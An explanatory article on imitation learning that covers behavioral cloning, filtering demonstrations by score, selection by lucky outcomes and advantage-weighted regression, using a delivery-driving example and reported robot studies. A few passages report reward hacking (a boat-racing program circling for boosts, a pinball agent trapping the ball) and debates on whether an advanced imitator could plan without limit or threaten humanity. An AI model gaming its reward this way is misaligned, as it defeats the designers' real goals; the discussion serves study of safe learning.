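# Filtering and Weighting Demonstrations to Imitate Only the Best Human Behavior

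## Imitation learning and the reasons to select among demonstrations

Imitation learning trains a machine to act by having it copy recorded behavior. To teach a robot arm to place a nut on a peg, for example, people steer the arm by remote control, and a neural network learns to do what they did. Each recording is called a demonstration. This avoids having to write rules for the task or define a numerical reward that the arm learns to maximize by trial and error. The approach suits tasks in which good behavior is easy to show but hard to specify, such as driving, handling objects or writing prose. The first stage of training a large language model is also imitation learning, because the model learns to predict text that people wrote.

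A system that copies people also copies their mistakes and bad habits, so designers often favor the demonstrations that score best on some measure. This tends to improve performance, but it also weakens one of the main reasons for trusting imitation, which is that an imitator should stay close to what humans do.

### From recordings to a policy

Suppose a delivery company has recorded 1,000 drives of one route, which is divided into 20 segments. In each segment, the driver faces a situation (position, traffic, traffic lights) and takes an action (a speed, a lane, braking or not). A trajectory is the sequence of 20 situations and 20 actions in one drive. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each situation s. The base distribution is the distribution of behavior in all 1,000 demonstrations, before any selection.

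Behavioral cloning, the simplest and most widely used form of imitation learning, trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's next action. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, write its objective as

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \pi(a_h^i \mid s_h^i)$$

Here n is the number of trajectories (1,000) and H is the number of steps in each (20). Training adjusts the network to maximize the sum, over all 20,000 recorded steps, of the log-probability that the policy gave to the action the driver took. This amounts to fitting whole drives, even though the sum covers only actions. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) shows that the log-probability of a trajectory splits into a term for the driver's choices, which the policy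 models, and a term for the world's responses to them, which does not depend on the policy and so drops out as a constant.

Because of the logarithm, the best policy matches the proportions in the data. If 700 drivers in one segment take the left lane and 300 take the right in identical conditions, a policy that gives the left lane probability 0.7 scores 700 log 0.7 + 300 log 0.3, or about −611 (in natural logarithms). A policy that gives it probability 0.9 scores lower, about −765. The objective does not depend on which lane is better.

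Language models fit the same scheme. The action is the next token (a word or a fragment of one), the situation is all the text so far, and the new situation is that text with the token added. A document is then a trajectory, and its author is the demonstrator. Rohatgi and colleagues formalize this by treating next-token prediction as a special case of behavioral cloning. A language model trained only to predict the next token therefore imitates the people who wrote its training text, both careful and careless, in the proportions in which they appear there.

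### KL divergence

The usual measure of how far one distribution of behavior has moved from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average of the logarithm of P(x)/Q(x) over behaviors x, weighted by P(x). It is zero when P and Q agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe it as the amount of evidence for P that an observer should expect to collect by watching behavior that P generates, without knowing whether P or Q is the source.

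In the lane example, the KL divergence from the drivers (0.7 and 0.3) to the lopsided policy (0.9 and 0.1) is about 0.154, which is the gap between the two sums above, 154, divided by 1,000 drivers. The two match because maximizing the cloning objective is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from demonstrators to clone, as *Learning Representative Trajectories of Dynamical Systems via Domain-Adaptive Imitation* (2023) also notes.

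KL divergence is not symmetric. Swapping P and Q in the lane example gives 0.116. The difference is harmless there, but it can be enormous when one distribution gives an action zero probability. If a demonstrator never performs some action and its clone performs it one time in a thousand, the divergence from demonstrator to clone, which training minimizes, is about 0.001, while the divergence from clone to demonstrator is infinite. Cohen and colleagues use a case of this form to show that a clone can do very well on its training objective and still do things its demonstrator never would.

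KL divergence can also keep a model close to its cloned version during later training. Developers of language models commonly follow cloning with reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, and add a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the cloned model. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) applies this idea to simulated cars. It first clones human drivers, then trains a driver by reward while penalizing it for departing from the clone.

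### What a clone of mixed demonstrators does

Textbooks such as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) present behavioral cloning with the assumption that the expert acts optimally, but real collections of demonstrations rarely meet it. Guo, Ren and colleagues measured the consequences in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) using robomimic, a public dataset for which six people steered a simulated robot arm by remote control. Its creators labelled two of the operators "Better", two "Okay" and two "Worse". Guo and colleagues cloned the Better and Worse operators separately, then mixtures of the two groups.

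On a task called Square, in which the arm places a nut on a rod, clones trained on 100 Better demonstrations succeeded in 55% of attempts within the usual limit of 25 seconds, while clones trained on 100 Worse demonstrations succeeded in 35%. The clones of slower operators were also slower. In the demonstrations, Worse operators took 1.74 times as long as Better ones to get from grasping the nut to placing it, and their clones took 1.95 times as long as the Better operators' clones.

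With a generous limit of 100 seconds, clones trained on a half-and-half mixture of Better and Worse demonstrations succeeded 47% of the time, less often than clones trained on the same number of demonstrations from the Better group (57%) or the Worse group (52%) alone. The margin between mixed and Worse is small (the 95% interval runs from one to nine percentage points), but the mixture also did worse than expected within the 25-second limit, where it needed 13% more demonstrations than the separate worth of the two groups predicts.

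These results largely support discarding the Worse operators' demonstrations. But in another experiment with 40 demonstrations, clones of a single Better operator had odds of success about 1.8 times as high as clones of both Better operators together. Some of the gain from selection may therefore come from consistency, and the rest from skill. The experiments covered two simulated tasks with demonstrations from four people, so the exact percentages should not be generalized far.

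The proportions of different demonstrations in a dataset matter even when all of them are competent. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) gives the example of OpenVLA, a model that controls robots from camera images and written instructions. To improve it, its developers sharply reduced their use of examples from DROID, a large and varied set of robot demonstrations.

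Plain imitation also has a ceiling, because a perfect clone misses patterns as often as the people it copies. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) suggests, with some hesitation, that people "very often" fail to notice and exploit patterns that their own evidence makes 99% likely to be real.

### The score and what it leaves out

Designers need a score to rank demonstrations and select among them. True quality is what the designers want, including whatever the score leaves out. Even the 25-second limit on Square is part of the choice of score and affects the results. Guo and colleagues found that it took 1.55 times as many Worse demonstrations as Better ones to reach the same success rate under that limit. With a 100-second limit, the ratio fell to 1.11, because most of the Worse operators' deficit on Square was slowness. On a second task, moving a can from one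 bin to another, it fell only from 1.88 to 1.61.

The delivery company scores its drives by speed. Ten of the 1,000 drives ran a red light, and the score does not record it.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, puts the relation in one line. True performance U* is the sum of an explicit reward U, which the designers wrote down, and an implicit reward I, which they did not:

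$$U^*(a) = U(a) + I(a)$$

For the delivery company, U is speed and I includes a large loss for each red light run. A system that maximizes only U will not avoid actions just because their I is terrible, and such systems have often produced odd results. Carey cites a boat-racing program that raised its score by circling to hit the same boost repeatedly and never finished the race. Simulated walkers that evolved for speed grew long legs and fell over. In Carey's own tests, reinforcement learning on the explicit reward alone earned a high explicit reward but did badly on the real task in all three environments. In one of them, a pinball game, the trained player trapped the ball between two bumpers and left it to bounce there.

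### Why imitation looks safe

A clone should not find solutions like these, because it does what some human might have done in the same situation, and most people in a boat race try to finish it. It also learns requirements that nobody wrote down. The driver stops at every red light in 990 of the company's 1,000 drives, so a clone of those drives will mostly stop too, even though nobody defined a penalty for running one. Carey formalizes this by requiring that the demonstrators' average implicit reward be no worse than some modest loss −k, so that they at least roughly satisfy whatever requirements the designers left out of the score.

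There is a mathematical reason why this works even for requirements nobody thought of. Rohatgi and colleagues note that, when the situation includes the history so far, the total variation distance between the clone's and the demonstrators' distributions of trajectories equals the most by which the clone's average rating could fall short of the demonstrators', over every possible way of rating a drive from 0 to 1. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any single event. If it is 0.02, the clone runs red lights at most two percentage points more often than the drivers do, even if nobody has ever counted red lights.

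A two-point bound gives little protection against a rare event. The drivers run a red light on 1% of drives, and the bound would allow the clone to do so on 3%. Reducing the distance takes enough data and a network that can represent the drivers' policy. If either is lacking, small errors can compound until a cloned car drifts off the road. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success once a policy acts on its own.

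Some researchers have taken the argument much further than delivery vans. *Just Imitate Humans?*, an informal post, proposes recording a group of people as they respond to images, videos and audio at a keyboard, training a policy to imitate them, and running many fast copies of it. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six published arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could threaten humanity's survival. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* raises an objection similar to those six. It argues that because human decisions come from planning, a network that predicts them well may develop its own planner, possibly with slight errors. Imitating a person who plans a few years ahead could then produce a clone that plans with no time limit.

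The two sides disagree about how an imitator behaves in situations that the demonstrations do not cover. Where the data are dense, a faulty planner inside the network would make wrong predictions, and training would correct it. In an unfamiliar situation, training has not made that correction. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, address this problem in theory. Their imitator keeps many candidate models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any leading candidate gives it. When the candidates disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator defers to the human with the remaining probability. They prove that an event unlikely under the demonstrator then has a bounded probability under the imitator. In a toy simulation of a travel agency, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps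 and, over 20 runs, never lost a client. Ordinary cloning has no such mechanism, so the safety case for the systems in use depends on how well the demonstrations cover the situations that come up.

### Three ways to select

Selecting among demonstrations means putting a weight on each example in the cloning loss. Light, Liu and Hu (2024) write the loss this way in *Dataset Distillation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* and treat plain cloning as the case where every weight is one.

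A designer can rank the drives by speed and clone only the fastest, which sets the weight of every other drive to zero. Another option is to keep all the drives but give each action more weight the better it turned out compared with the average result from the same situation. A third is to label each drive with its score during training and then give the finished policy a top score as its target.

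All three raise the score by moving the policy away from the base distribution, and the safety case for imitation was about that distribution. Michael Cohen and Hutter defend plain imitation as probably safe. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, which Cohen also co-wrote, argues that a strong reward maximizer can get around a KL constraint to an imitator, because the imitator must leave some probability on actions that its demonstrator would never take. Selection falls between plain imitation and strong reward maximization. If the company keeps the top tenth of its drives, it has built what the AI safety literature calls a quantilizer, an agent with a provable limit on how much worse than its demonstrators it can do. The limit loosens as the kept fraction shrinks. Running a red light saves time, so the ten drives that did so are probably nearer the top of a speed ranking than the bottom,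 and they would make up more of the selected set than the one in a hundred they were before.

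## Copying only the highest-scoring demonstrations

The most direct way to select among the delivery company's drives is to clone only the fastest ones. Researchers call this filtered behavioral cloning, or top-percent cloning. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) traces it to a 2021 paper that used it as a simple baseline for a more elaborate method.

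### The procedure

The designers first give each trajectory τ a score g(τ), usually the sum of the rewards along it. For the company, the score is the driving time with a minus sign. They then find the threshold g_q that only the top fraction q of trajectories reaches, discard every trajectory below it, and run ordinary behavioral cloning on the rest:

$$\hat{\pi}_q = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i:\; g(\tau_i)\,\ge\, g_q}\;\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \pi(a_h^i \mid s_h^i)$$

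The condition under the first sum is the only change from the plain cloning objective. At q = 0.1, the company trains on 100 drives (2,000 recorded steps) instead of 1,000 drives (20,000 steps).

The filter accepts or rejects whole drives, so it keeps a fast drive that includes one clumsy lane change and discards a slow drive whose driver handled 19 segments perfectly before getting stuck behind a bus. The score is used only for filtering, so the clone does not search for faster ways to drive.

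No formula gives the right q. Each value needs its own training run, and designers then have to test each resulting policy on the task, because a policy's error on recorded data is a poor guide to how well it will perform. Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2022) give this as the reason tuning takes so much effort on physical robots, in *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source*.

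### Better examples, but fewer of them

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, give a bound that shows what filtering gains and what it costs. They assume that the total reward of a trajectory never exceeds 1, as in a task that ends in success or failure. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the expected shortfall of a clone against the best possible policy is at most of the order of

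$$\frac{(C^*-1)\,H}{2} \;+\; \frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,H}{N}$$

H is the length of the task, N is the number of recorded steps and |S| is the number of distinct situations. C* measures how far the demonstrators are from the best policy. It is the smallest number such that the best policy never visits a situation or takes an action more than C* times as often as the demonstrations do. If the demonstrators follow the best policy exactly, C* is 1 and the first term is zero.

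The first term comes from the demonstrators' imperfections, and more data of the same kind does not reduce it. The second comes from situations missing from the recordings, where the clone that Kumar and colleagues analyze picks an action at random. This second term halves when the amount of data doubles.

Filtering replaces N with qN, which multiplies the second term by 1/q, but it may also bring C* closer to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first term is 0.15 and the second is 0.02, for a total of 0.17. If keeping the best half of the demonstrations cuts the first term to 0.05, the total falls to 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09. Keeping only the best tenth makes the total at least 0.20 even if the first term disappears, which is worse than not filtering. If the demonstrators were already optimal, filtering can only make the bound worse.

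The bound treats all situations as unrelated, but a neural network applies what it learns in one situation to similar ones. Losing data therefore still lowers a real clone's performance, but by less than the second term suggests.

Long tasks make the trade-off worse. If the company's drivers handle each of the 20 segments well half the time, independently of the others, the 1,000 drives contain about 500 good examples of every segment, but only about one drive in a million would be good from start to finish. The top tenth of the drives average about 14 good segments, so a clone of them handles about 14 segments well, compared with 10 for a clone of all the drives. Keeping only the ten best drives raises this to about 16. A method that selected good examples segment by segment could reach 20 while still learning from half the data.

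Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove more generally that designers may have to set q exponentially small in H to compete with the best policy. In one deterministic environment they construct, only trajectories that score above H/2 indicate the better first action, and fewer than one in 10^(H/2) scores that high. A 20-step task would therefore need on the order of ten billion trajectories to yield one that does.

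### Filtered cloning against offline reinforcement learning

The main alternative to filtered cloning is offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recordings without making new attempts at the task. Most methods estimate how much reward each action leads to and favor actions with high estimates, while penalizing actions that rarely appear in the recordings. Because they evaluate individual actions, they can combine the good first half of one trajectory with the good second half of another.

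Kumar and colleagues argue that offline reinforcement learning keeps an advantage over cloning even when the cloning data is filtered. Filtering shrinks C* and N but leaves the form of cloning's error bound alone, so the bound still grows in proportion to the task length H. For one careful offline method trained on noisy data, they prove a bound that grows only with the square root of H. When a task becomes 100 times longer, the filtered-cloning bound grows 100-fold and the offline method's bound about 10-fold. The square-root result requires the noisy recordings to include, often enough, every situation and action that the best policy visits with more than negligible frequency.

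Their main experiments did not include filtered cloning, but one comparison approximates it. On three robot-manipulation tasks, clones trained on expert data succeeded in 14.5%, 17.4% and 33.2% of attempts. Offline reinforcement learning on the same amount of noisy data, which included failures, succeeded in 85.7%, 90.3% and 92.4%. Training on pure expert data is roughly equivalent to perfect filtering that doesn't shrink the dataset, so the gap is hard to close by filtering alone. But the offline method needed careful tuning. With expert data and standard settings, it did no better than cloning on most tasks, and in a medium-sized maze it succeeded 20.8% of the time, against 53.2% for the clone.

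Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested filtered cloning on selected datasets from D4RL, a public benchmark made up mostly of recordings of simulated robots. Two offline reinforcement learning methods beat both plain and filtered cloning on most of these datasets, by the widest margin in mazes where no single recording shows a good route from start to finish. Kumar and colleagues cite four earlier papers that suggest plain or filtered cloning has an advantage on other tasks.

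Small differences in these comparisons are weak evidence that one method is better. Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, raised the total score of one offline method on simulated walking tasks from 525 to 702 through implementation choices alone, such as adding a normalization layer to the network. They also found that the winning method depends heavily on the dataset. Filtered cloning is much less fragile. In Zhou and colleagues' robot experiments, training a clone took about three minutes and needed no tuning, whereas the offline methods took 4 to 24 hours, and 8 of 16 training runs of one of them never converged.

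*Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering* (2025) repeats the 2022 conclusion that offline reinforcement learning beats cloning on noisy expert data. It moves the filter inside the offline method, where it drops single steps instead of whole trajectories. But *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, reports that cloning without rewards matches many popular offline methods on D4RL if the network is expressive enough. On one dataset of a simulated hopping robot, a standard clone scored 52.9, a clone built on a consistency model (a relative of image-generating diffusion models) scored 71.7, and six offline methods scored between 57.0 and 95.4.

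The standard clone in that comparison models its next action as a single bell curve. If half of the drivers pass a parked truck on the left and half on the right, the best-fitting curve peaks in the middle, at the truck. Filtering can hide this defect by leaving only one of the two habits in the data. Some of the gain attributed to better demonstrations in older experiments may therefore have come from less varied ones, and a more expressive network would have achieved the same gain without discarding any data.

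### Tests on physical robots

Zhou and colleagues tried filtering on a real robot arm with four tasks: reaching a position, sliding a heavy glass lid along a table, lifting the lid, and picking it up and placing it on a chopping board. They scored each trajectory by the highest reward reached during it. The table gives mean scores with one standard deviation across test runs.

| Task | Share kept | Trajectories kept | Filtered clone | Clone of all data |
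|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 90% | 900 | 0.899 ± 0.037 | 0.924 ± 0.048 |
| Slide | 90% | 657 | 0.659 ± 0.152 | 0.681 ± 0.147 |
| Lift | 90% | 554 | 0.784 ± 0.157 | 0.823 ± 0.177 |
| Pick and place | 90% | 548 | 0.789 ± 0.204 | 0.818 ± 0.185 |
| Pick and place | 70% | 426 | 0.789 ± 0.290 | 0.818 ± 0.185 |
| Pick and place | 50% | 304 | 0.723 ± 0.217 | 0.818 ± 0.185 |

The filtered clone scored lower in every row, but each filtered clone had about a dozen test runs, and no single gap reaches two standard errors. The experiment shows no gain from filtering, though it does not establish that filtering hurts.

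It was also a hard test of filtering, because there was little bad behavior to remove. The demonstrations came from hand-written control programs that mostly succeeded, averaging 0.960 on reaching against 0.963 for a human operator. Zhou and colleagues ran the test only to check that their data were good enough for cloning. In the last row, every demonstration the clone copied scored at least 0.935, yet the clone averaged 0.723. It fell short because it copied good demonstrations imperfectly, and halving the data could hardly help with that.

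In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) designed a filter, Demo-SCORE, for this second kind of failure. All of their demonstrations succeed at the task, so success can't be used to rank them. Demo-SCORE instead filters out demonstrations that the robot cannot reproduce reliably. For example, a person may be able to lift a spoon by the edge of its bowl every time, while a robot that copies the grip often drops it.

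The method starts by cloning all of the demonstrations. At several points during training (four in the main simulations), the unfinished clone attempts the task, typically 100 times, and the researchers record which attempts succeed. They then train small classifiers to predict from the robot's state at a given moment whether the attempt will succeed, and choose among them by their accuracy on attempts from the last of the four points. Finally, the chosen classifier rates each demonstration by the average predicted chance of success over its T steps:

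$$\bar{p}(\tau) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P(\text{success} \mid s_t)$$

The researchers keep a demonstration if this average exceeds the average over the robot's own attempts, and they train the final policy on what remains.

In simulation, Chen and colleagues mixed one skilled person's demonstrations with demonstrations by programs that used other grips. On a task of placing a square nut on a peg, policies cloned from all the data succeeded 79.9% of the time on average, and policies cloned from the filtered data succeeded 94.4%. The best earlier method, which added the robot's own successful attempts to the unfiltered data, reached 88.2%. Across both simulated tasks, they report gains of 15 to 35 percentage points over cloning all the data.

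On four tasks with real robot arms, filtering raised success rates by 15 to 40 points, with an average of almost 30. Each success rate comes from 30 trials, so a 15-point gain on one task could be chance, but four large gains in the same direction are unlikely to be chance. On a fifth, longer task, filling a cup with jellybeans, the policy cloned from all the data never finished, while the one cloned from the filtered data finished 20% of the time.

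Demo-SCORE probably succeeded where the top-percent filter of Zhou and colleagues did not because its data contained demonstrations worth removing and its score could identify them. Chen and colleagues deliberately included grips that were hard for the robot, and their filter measured how well the robot copied each kind of demonstration, which a demonstration's own reward does not show. The share it discarded also depended on the data, ranging from 16% to 67% on the nut task, whereas a fixed q removes the same share even when every demonstration is good. The two studies used different tasks, networks and demonstrators, so the comparison is not clean. But a weak network cannot explain the gain, because the clones trained before and after filtering were of expressive types that can represent several strategies at once.

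The improvement also fits the gain from consistency that Guo and colleagues found among competent operators. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) rebuilt Demo-SCORE as a baseline and found that a simpler rule, which favors demonstrations resembling the robot's successful attempts, performed about as well. The record of the robot's own successes and failures therefore seems to matter more than the exact form of the classifier.

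The method requires a robot that can safely fail dozens or hundreds of times and a first clone that succeeds at least occasionally. Chen and colleagues warn that discarding demonstrations can also narrow the range of situations the policy has seen, including those that require recovering from a mistake. They recommend using the filter only in the last stage of training, after the policy has learned from a broad collection of demonstrations.

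### Selecting lucky outcomes

The calculations so far assume that a high score reflects good driving, but scores also depend on luck. Suppose half of the 1,000 drives use route A, which always takes 30 minutes. The other half use route B, which takes 20 minutes one time in ten, when a drawbridge is down, and 40 minutes otherwise. Route B averages 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 40 = 38 minutes, so route A is eight minutes faster on average.

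The 50 fastest drives all took route B on a lucky day. If the company keeps the fastest 5%, its clone always takes route B and averages 38 minutes. A plain clone of all the drives chooses each route half the time and averages 34 minutes. The table shows results for other selection fractions.

| Selection fraction q | Drives kept | Share of kept drives on route B | Average time of the kept drives | Average time of the clone |
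|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50% | 34.0 min | 34.0 min |
| 0.55 | 550 | 9% | 29.1 min | 30.7 min |
| 0.2 | 200 | 25% | 27.5 min | 32.0 min |
| 0.1 | 100 | 50% | 25.0 min | 34.0 min |
| 0.05 | 50 | 100% | 20.0 min | 38.0 min |

A mild filter helps because it removes the unlucky drives on route B. Each stricter filter after that improves the average time of the kept drives but makes the clone worse, so a manager who chose the filter by that average would pick the worst setting in the table.

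Plain cloning can ignore how the world responds to the driver because the responses in the recordings have the same distribution as those on the road. Filtering by outcome breaks that match. The drawbridge is down on 10% of all drives along route B but on 100% of the kept ones, and the clone can copy the drivers' choice of route without being able to copy the bridge. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give the resulting policy in closed form for learners that aim at an exact score. For a filter, the same reasoning gives

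$$\pi_q(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \ge g_q \mid s, a)}{P(g \ge g_q \mid s)}$$

Here π₀ is the demonstrators' policy. Filtering multiplies the probability of each action by how often that action leads to a top score, divided by the average over all actions. At q = 0.05, the new probability of route B is 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1, and that of route A is zero. The formula does not include an action's average result, so an action that usually goes badly and occasionally goes very well can become more probable than one that reliably goes well.

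Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) describe a similar case in *You Can't Count on Luck*, where a gambler tries three options equally often. One option always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the third never pays 1. In the rounds that paid exactly 1, the gambler chose the sure option two-thirds of the time and the second option one-third of the time, so a policy cloned from those rounds averages (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) = −0.17. More data does not change this result, because the proportions stay the same.

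Filtering can still help in a game of chance. In one example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a good action wins with probability 1 − ε and a bad one with probability ε, but the demonstrators choose the good action only a fraction ε of the time. With ε = 0.01, they win about 2% of their rounds. Half of those wins come from the rare good action and half from the common bad action getting lucky, so a policy cloned from the winning rounds wins 50% of the time. That is a 25-fold improvement, although always choosing the good action would win 99% of the time. Because every round ends in a win or a loss, no higher score threshold would separate skill from luck.

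Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a general limit. For a policy that aims at a given score, the gap between that target and the average score it achieves is at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

where ε is the largest chance at any step that the world departs from its usual response, and α is the smallest share of trajectories, over all starting points, that reach the target. They obtain essentially the same result for filtered cloning, with α defined by the threshold. Selection is therefore reliable only while the kept share is much larger than the share of trajectories that owe their scores to luck. The routes follow the same pattern. For q up to 0.55, the clone's average time is 30 + 0.4/q minutes, so halving q doubles the time lost to lucky selection.

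Standard tests rarely reveal this problem. Paster and colleagues point out that most benchmarks for offline learning, including simulated walking and Atari games, are deterministic or nearly so. In these benchmarks, a sequence of actions that worked once will usually work again. Driving and conversation are less predictable, so good benchmark results for filtered cloning are weak evidence of how well it would work there.

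### Scoring by expected outcome

The remedy is to score each drive by the average result of its choices. The company can give every drive on route A a score of 30 minutes and every drive on route B a score of 38, regardless of how long each drive took. The top half then contains only drives on route A, and the clone takes 30 minutes.

This is easy with two named routes and hundreds of drives on each, but in most tasks nobody knows in advance which trajectories count as the same choice. ESPER, a method by Paster and colleagues, trains a network to sort trajectories into groups whose labels help to predict the demonstrator's actions but not how the world responds. For example, a label may record that a driver took route B, but not that the bridge was down at the time. A second network then estimates the average score of each group, and ESPER labels each step with that estimate instead of the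 achieved score. Finally, it trains a policy to produce the actions that go with a requested average score. The company could also use the estimates to rank drives for a filter.

In the gambling task, a policy trained on realized scores averaged −0.02 at its best setting, while ESPER reached the maximum of 1. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, in which new tiles appear at random, the policy trained on realized scores got 0.57 and ESPER got 0.81. Raising the amount of data from 5% to 100% of five million frames did not improve the policy trained on realized scores. Both experiments used policies that take a target score as an input, not filtered clones, but the failure comes from selecting by outcome, which both methods do.

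Paster and colleagues prove that aiming at an outcome works consistently only if knowing the outcome gives no extra information about how the world will respond to the actions. The remedy can go wrong when the recordings leave out something the demonstrators knew. If some drivers on route B had heard on the radio that the bridge was down, their fast drives resulted from good judgment, but if the recordings omit the radio, the averaging discards that judgment as if it were luck. ESPER also needs a reasonably accurate model of how the world responds, and its training is sensitive to settings. A simpler alternative is to estimate the value of each action from all the recordings that contain it, then filter or weight individual actions by that estimate.

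Averaging scores does not account for dangers that never appear in the recordings. Suppose the company subtracts 1,000 minutes from the score for every crash, and that running a red light saves one minute but causes a crash one time in a hundred. Running the light then carries an expected penalty of ten minutes, far more than the minute it saves. But only ten of the company's drives ran a red light, and the chance that none of them crashed is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If none did, running the light raised each of the ten scores, and their average, by one minute. The filter would then favor drivers who ran the light without crashing, even though the score penalizes crashes correctly.

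## Weighting each action by how much better than average it was

A filter on whole drives discards the good segments of a slow drive, and it can mistake luck for skill. Judging each action by the average result of taking it reduces both problems. The usual measure is the action's advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Q(s, a) is the average total reward from situation s onward when a driver takes action a there and then drives as the demonstrators usually do. V(s) is the average total reward from s over all the actions the demonstrators take there. If drivers at a junction need another 12 minutes on average, and those who take the slip road need 11.4, the slip road has an advantage of 0.6 minutes.

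Advantage weighting is behavioral cloning that weights each recorded action in proportion to the exponential of its advantage. In *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) derive the exponential from the goal of improving on the demonstrators as much as possible without moving far from their behavior.

### Deriving the weights

Let μ(a | s) be the probability that the demonstrators take action a in situation s (the π₀ of the filtering formula), and let J be the average total reward of a policy. When a new policy π takes an action, the reward it collects plus the resulting change in V averages out to that action's advantage. Over a whole drive, the intermediate values of V cancel, which leaves the total reward minus V at the starting point. On average, this is the improvement of π over μ:

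$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} A(s_h,a_h)\right]$$

The average on the right is over drives by π, and no such drives have been recorded. Peng and colleagues therefore replace the situations π would reach with those in the recordings. This is accurate only while π stays close to μ, so they require the KL divergence of π from μ, averaged over the recorded situations, to stay below a limit ε.

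A Lagrange multiplier β turns this limit into a price on divergence, and the problem splits into a separate one for each situation:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}$$

The probabilities must also add up to one, which takes another multiplier, α. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a | s) to zero gives A(s, a) − β log(π(a | s)/μ(a | s)) − β − α = 0. Solving for π, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities add up to one, gives

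$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{\mu(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(A(s,a)/\beta\big)}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s)=\sum_{a'}\mu(a'\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(A(s,a')/\beta\big)$$

The best policy is the demonstrators' policy with each action's probability multiplied by an exponential weight and then rescaled. A tighter limit ε corresponds to a higher temperature β. Peng and colleagues set β to 0.05 in all their experiments instead of choosing ε.

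The remaining step is to train a network to match π\*. Minimizing the KL divergence from π\* to the network means maximizing the average of log π(a | s) over actions drawn from π\*. Since π\* is just μ with weights, the same average can run over the demonstrators' recorded actions:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \exp\!\big(A(s_h^i,a_h^i)/\beta\big)\,\log \pi(a_h^i\mid s_h^i)$$

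The exponential factor is the only change from plain cloning. Training takes two ordinary supervised fits. The first predicts the future reward from each situation, which gives V, and the second trains the weighted policy.

The last formula omits 1/Z(s), which Peng and colleagues drop. This makes no difference if the policy can treat every situation separately, but it can matter for a network, which shares its parameters across situations. The omission is also why V matters. If Z(s) were kept, subtracting V would change nothing, because V is the same for every action in a situation and the rescaling would cancel it. Without Z(s) or V, the weight of an action would depend mainly on how much reward was still to come. At β = 5, an action three minutes from the destination would count about 220 times as much as one 30 minutes away, however good either action was. When Peng and colleagues removed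 V from the weights in their tests, performance fell noticeably.

### One junction at several temperatures

Suppose 70% of the company's drivers wait at a red light at one junction, 25% take a slip road around it, and 5% cut across the forecourt of a petrol station. The slip road saves one minute compared with waiting, and the forecourt saves three. The average saving is 0.25 × 1 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.4 minutes, so the advantages are −0.4, 0.6 and 2.6. At β = 1, the savings give relative weights of 1, e¹ ≈ 2.7 and e³ ≈ 20, and multiplying these by the share of drivers who take each route gives 0.70, 0.68 and 1.00. Dividing each product by their sum gives the new policy's probabilities.

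| Temperature β | Wait | Slip road | Forecourt | Average minutes saved | KL divergence from the drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 2.74 | 2.37 |

When β is very high, every weight is close to one and the formula reduces to plain cloning. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the best action that appears in the data. An action that no driver took has probability zero at any temperature, because the formula multiplies its weight by μ(a | s) = 0. A trained network only approximates the formula, and like any clone it may give a little probability to actions that nobody took.

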